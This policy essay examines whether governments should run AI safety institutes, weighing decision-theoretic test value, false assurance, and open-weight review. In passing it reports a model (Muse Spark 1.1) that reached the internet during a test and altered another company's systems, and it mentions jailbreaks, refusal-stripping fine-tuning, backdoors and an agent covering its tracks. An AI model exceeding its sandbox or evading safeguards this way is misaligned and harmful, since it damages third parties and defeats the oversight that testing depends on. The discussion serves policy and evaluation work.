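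They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at points an attack must pass through. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also recommend judging each release by its marginal risk. Operators of hosted models have an advantage because they can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal much more about intent than a single request.

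The essay's advice on red-teaming is the most relevant to safety institutes. Narayanan and Kapoor think testers should find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, so that others can build defences in time. They think testers should stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Their example of a new capability is an AI system that gathers information from social media, writes a phishing message, takes over an account, copies out data and hides its tracks.

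They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have little incentive to do it well. A company that finds its model producing dangerous text can train the model to stop. But a company that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may learn that the model is dangerous in a way it can't fix. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous model, so it is better off not finding out. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was a rare exception.

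### What the essay implies for an institute

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no institute can certify that a model is safe from misuse, which is the job the fourth premise describes. But they also ask for independent testers who measure new dangers and warn defenders, which is close to what AISI does with its simulated networks. Their argument therefore supports having an institute that measures capability.

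Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that aligning and red-teaming models have some use, but the title of their essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, goes too far. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. O'Brien and colleagues later gave a good example of a protection in the model by filtering dangerous biology out of training data. This made the model harder to misuse because it had less of that knowledge to give, and the protection didn't depend on guessing users' intentions.

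The argument about context is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. A model that writes one email receives little information about the attack, but a model that breaks into a network from start to finish has to process information about much of the target. Its refusals and monitoring can therefore be based on more evidence. They can still be wrong, because an attacker can claim to be running an authorised security test.

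Later evidence on biology is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that models added little because the information was already online, but AISI found that novices using models were much better at planning laboratory work. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not clearly help novices complete that work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the practical steps are harder.

### What a test is worth

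A test is valuable if it leads to better decisions. Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare for a new model that has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Preparing costs 10 units. A dangerous model would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared country and 20 to a prepared one.

Without a test, never preparing costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average. Always preparing costs 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, so the government should always prepare. With a perfect test, it prepares only when the model is dangerous, and the average cost is 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6. The perfect test is therefore worth 14 − 6 = 8.

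Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. The test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 8 of the harmless ones. Preparing for those 24 costs 240. The 16 dangerous models it caught cause 320 in harm, and the 4 it missed cause 400. The total is 960, or 9.6 per model, so the test is worth 4.4 per model.

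| What the government does | Average cost | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares for every model, with no test | 14 | – |
| Follows a perfect test | 6 | 8 |
| Follows the imperfect test | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| Tests only the refusals and ignores the result | 14 | 0 |
| Tests only the refusals and trusts the result | 20 | −6 |

The last two rows assume that testers examine models only with their safeguards on, and that every model passes because it refuses harmful requests well. The test then doesn't show which models are dangerous. A sensible government ignores the result and prepares anyway, but one that trusts it never prepares and ends up worse off than if it had not tested.

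Between these extremes, a test can still be worthless if it misses too many dangerous models. With the same specificity, a test that catches fewer than about 49 per cent of them leaves so much risk after a pass that the government should prepare anyway. This is a problem for the staged testing that UK AISI described in its first year, which uses automated tests taking a few days to decide whether experts should spend weeks on a closer look. If the quick tests miss a dangerous model, the experts never examine it. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how often this would happen.

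A test is also useless if it cannot change any decision. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, reports that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. During that time, the test could not help anyone outside the department, however accurate it was.

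The figure of 20 per cent is invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In this example, though, the government doesn't need a precise estimate. With the other figures fixed, a perfect test is worth at least 3.5 for any probability of danger between 5 and 50 per cent. It is worth most, 8.75, at 12.5 per cent, where the government would otherwise be indifferent between preparing and not preparing.

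### A pass that people misread

The loss of 6 in the table is the harm from false assurance. An institute can warn in its report that it tested only hacking, or only one version, but a minister or customer may remember only that the model passed. Oktenli used this danger to argue against federal testing of open-weight models.

Good test results can be misleading. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could look accurate by picking up cases that doctors had already noticed.

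An institute can reduce the risk of false assurance by reporting what a model did and which safeguards were on, and by never giving an overall pass. UK AISI and CAISI did this fairly well in their joint report on Kimi K3. They called it a preliminary assessment and gave Kimi K3's overall score a wider margin of error than other models' scores, because that score came from a single set of tasks. But careful wording can't stop a company from advertising that a government tested its model, so false assurance remains a real risk of official testing.

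### Whether private testers could do the work

A sceptic can accept that capability tests are useful but doubt that a government should run them. Private groups have produced much of the best evidence on safeguards, including FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models and Gray Swan's contests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants CAISI's annual budget to rise from about $15 million to $84 million, but even it says that industry already excels at testing general capabilities, and its proposal assigns few staff to that work.

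Google would go further in using private testers. It has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits of leading models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

A second tester is worth less than the first but can still be worth paying for. Suppose the government in the earlier example adds a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are independent of the first's, and prepares if either test flags a model. Its average cost falls from 9.6 to about 8.1, a saving of 1.5, which is about a third of what the first test saved. If the second tester uses the same methods and makes the same mistakes as the first, the average cost stays at 9.6.

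Public and private testers find different things. For example, AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, but FAR.AI searched later and found none.

The best reason to have a public tester is that it can use secret information. To judge whether a model would help a particular terrorist group, a tester has to know what the group can already do and where it is stuck. UK AISI notes that this work often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which a government can share more easily with its own staff than with a company. IFP adds that nobody in the market has enough reason to answer some questions, such as whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal) that would make them unsafe for essential infrastructure.

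Independence is also a good reason to have a public institute, but a weaker one. A private company that sells testing to developers has a reason to keep them happy, whereas a public institute does not need their fees. But the institute does need developers' cooperation to test hosted models before release, and it answers to politicians, who can suppress its results or simply not release them, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. Narayanan and Kapoor were wary of both private groups and public bodies. They noted that a few organisations in the effective altruism movement had funded much of the early work on biological risks from AI. They also cited complaints from members of Congress about the lack of transparency in how the US institute planned to fund outside evaluations.

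Governments also need advice from people who understand the tests. According to IFP, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. AEI, another US think tank, blames such rushed responses on a lack of information and wants the government to see developers' own evaluations early, including classified ones. A minister could hire a private firm to explain them, but would then have to judge whether the firm was right. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect that without a capable civilian body, intelligence agencies would take over, test models in secret and favour heavy restrictions.

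### Small countries

The argument about duplication is strongest against small institutes. If Australia's institute repeated AISI's hacking tests with far less money and equipment, it would probably learn little. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) replies that a country without its own experts depends on others, who can use that dependence in negotiations. This looked more plausible after the White House briefly asked American developers to keep new models from Britain. But a national institute would not have removed the dependence, because Australia also needs developers' permission to test hosted models before release. On its own, the institute can test open-weight models and interpret other people's results.

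A smaller safety institute can also take on work that larger institutes neglect. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australian researchers contributed. A model's internal signal for refusal can differ greatly between languages, so safety in English may not carry over. Australia's AI Safety Institute also plans to monitor how AI affects Australian families, businesses and communities, which a British team is unlikely to do.

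A safety institute may have more trouble finding good staff than useful work. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports on a poll of 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy, who were enthusiastic about the planned Australian institute but warned that too much bureaucracy could put off the best candidates.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

A government could spend an institute's budget on repairing software or preparing for epidemics instead. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep powerful models from bad actors take money and attention away from patching, which already can't keep up with reported flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund security work by open-source programmers, small businesses and local utilities.

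These are good uses of money, and the government should fund some of them without waiting for test results. If preparing in the earlier example cost 1 instead of 10, always preparing would cost 5 on average. A perfect test would be worth only 0.8, and the imperfect one would be worth nothing, because the government should prepare even if the model passed. The same is probably true of cheap protections that also help against ordinary hackers and natural diseases. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to screen DNA orders, watch for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment well before a model makes these measures urgent.

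Tests help more with expensive or disruptive measures, such as taking old systems offline, and with deciding what to protect first. The Stimson Center mainly argues against restricting access to models, and its argument does not show that measuring their abilities is wasteful. Testing is also not the reason software repair is short of money. The Trump administration proposed cutting the US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027, more than eight times what IFP wants for the whole of CAISI. But if a government had to choose, a well-run patching programme could easily do more good than a testing team whose reports nobody used.

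### Whether official review should cover open-weight models

The US government's voluntary review of new models exempts open-weight ones, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published the review's framework.

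MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese models. Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models because they think open ones increase competition and help defenders. Oktenli raised the more technical objection that altered copies soon make a federal test out of date.

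Oktenli is right about refusals, but fine-tuning a model to remove them usually leaves its abilities largely intact. Measuring the released model's abilities is therefore still a good guide to what most variants can do, although specialised training or better tools could make some variants more dangerous.

A review that counted only abilities might be too strict. A hosted model can pass because of its filters, but reviewers of an open-weight model would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that this could make the standard for open releases prohibitively high. They want CAISI to develop suitable tests for open-weight models now, because frightened officials without evidence will probably start with a ban.

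MacCarthy would include open-weight models and ban those that fail. He answers the objection about removable safeguards by noting that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. That reply is weaker now that companies offer little fine-tuning of their strongest models and keep filters around the copies they host. In January 2024, when open and closed access looked more alike, Stanford HAI advised policymakers to focus on how people use models instead of separating open from closed.

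MacCarthy's better example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake, and altered another company's internal systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in dropping safety tests for the newer model just because anyone will be able to download it. A model could do the same damage while working for an honest customer, even if no one had removed its safeguards.

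People disagree about whether a ban on dangerous models could work. MacCarthy argues that it would confine them to marginal use, because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security, objects that nobody can recall weights from machines that already hold them, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It proposes publishing test results first, turning them into standards for cloud companies and buyers, and then using the evidence to justify narrower restrictions. A ban could deter ordinary companies and casual misusers, but it would do little to stop a foreign government or criminal group that already had a copy.

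A review can be useful without a ban. If testers find a dangerous ability before a developer publishes the weights, the developer can delay the release or warn defenders. It can't recall the model after publication. Foreign developers may ignore the findings, but defenders can still use them. Even Oktenli wants developers to publish capability evaluations, so he and MacCarthy mainly disagree about whether the government should conduct the review and have the power to act on it.
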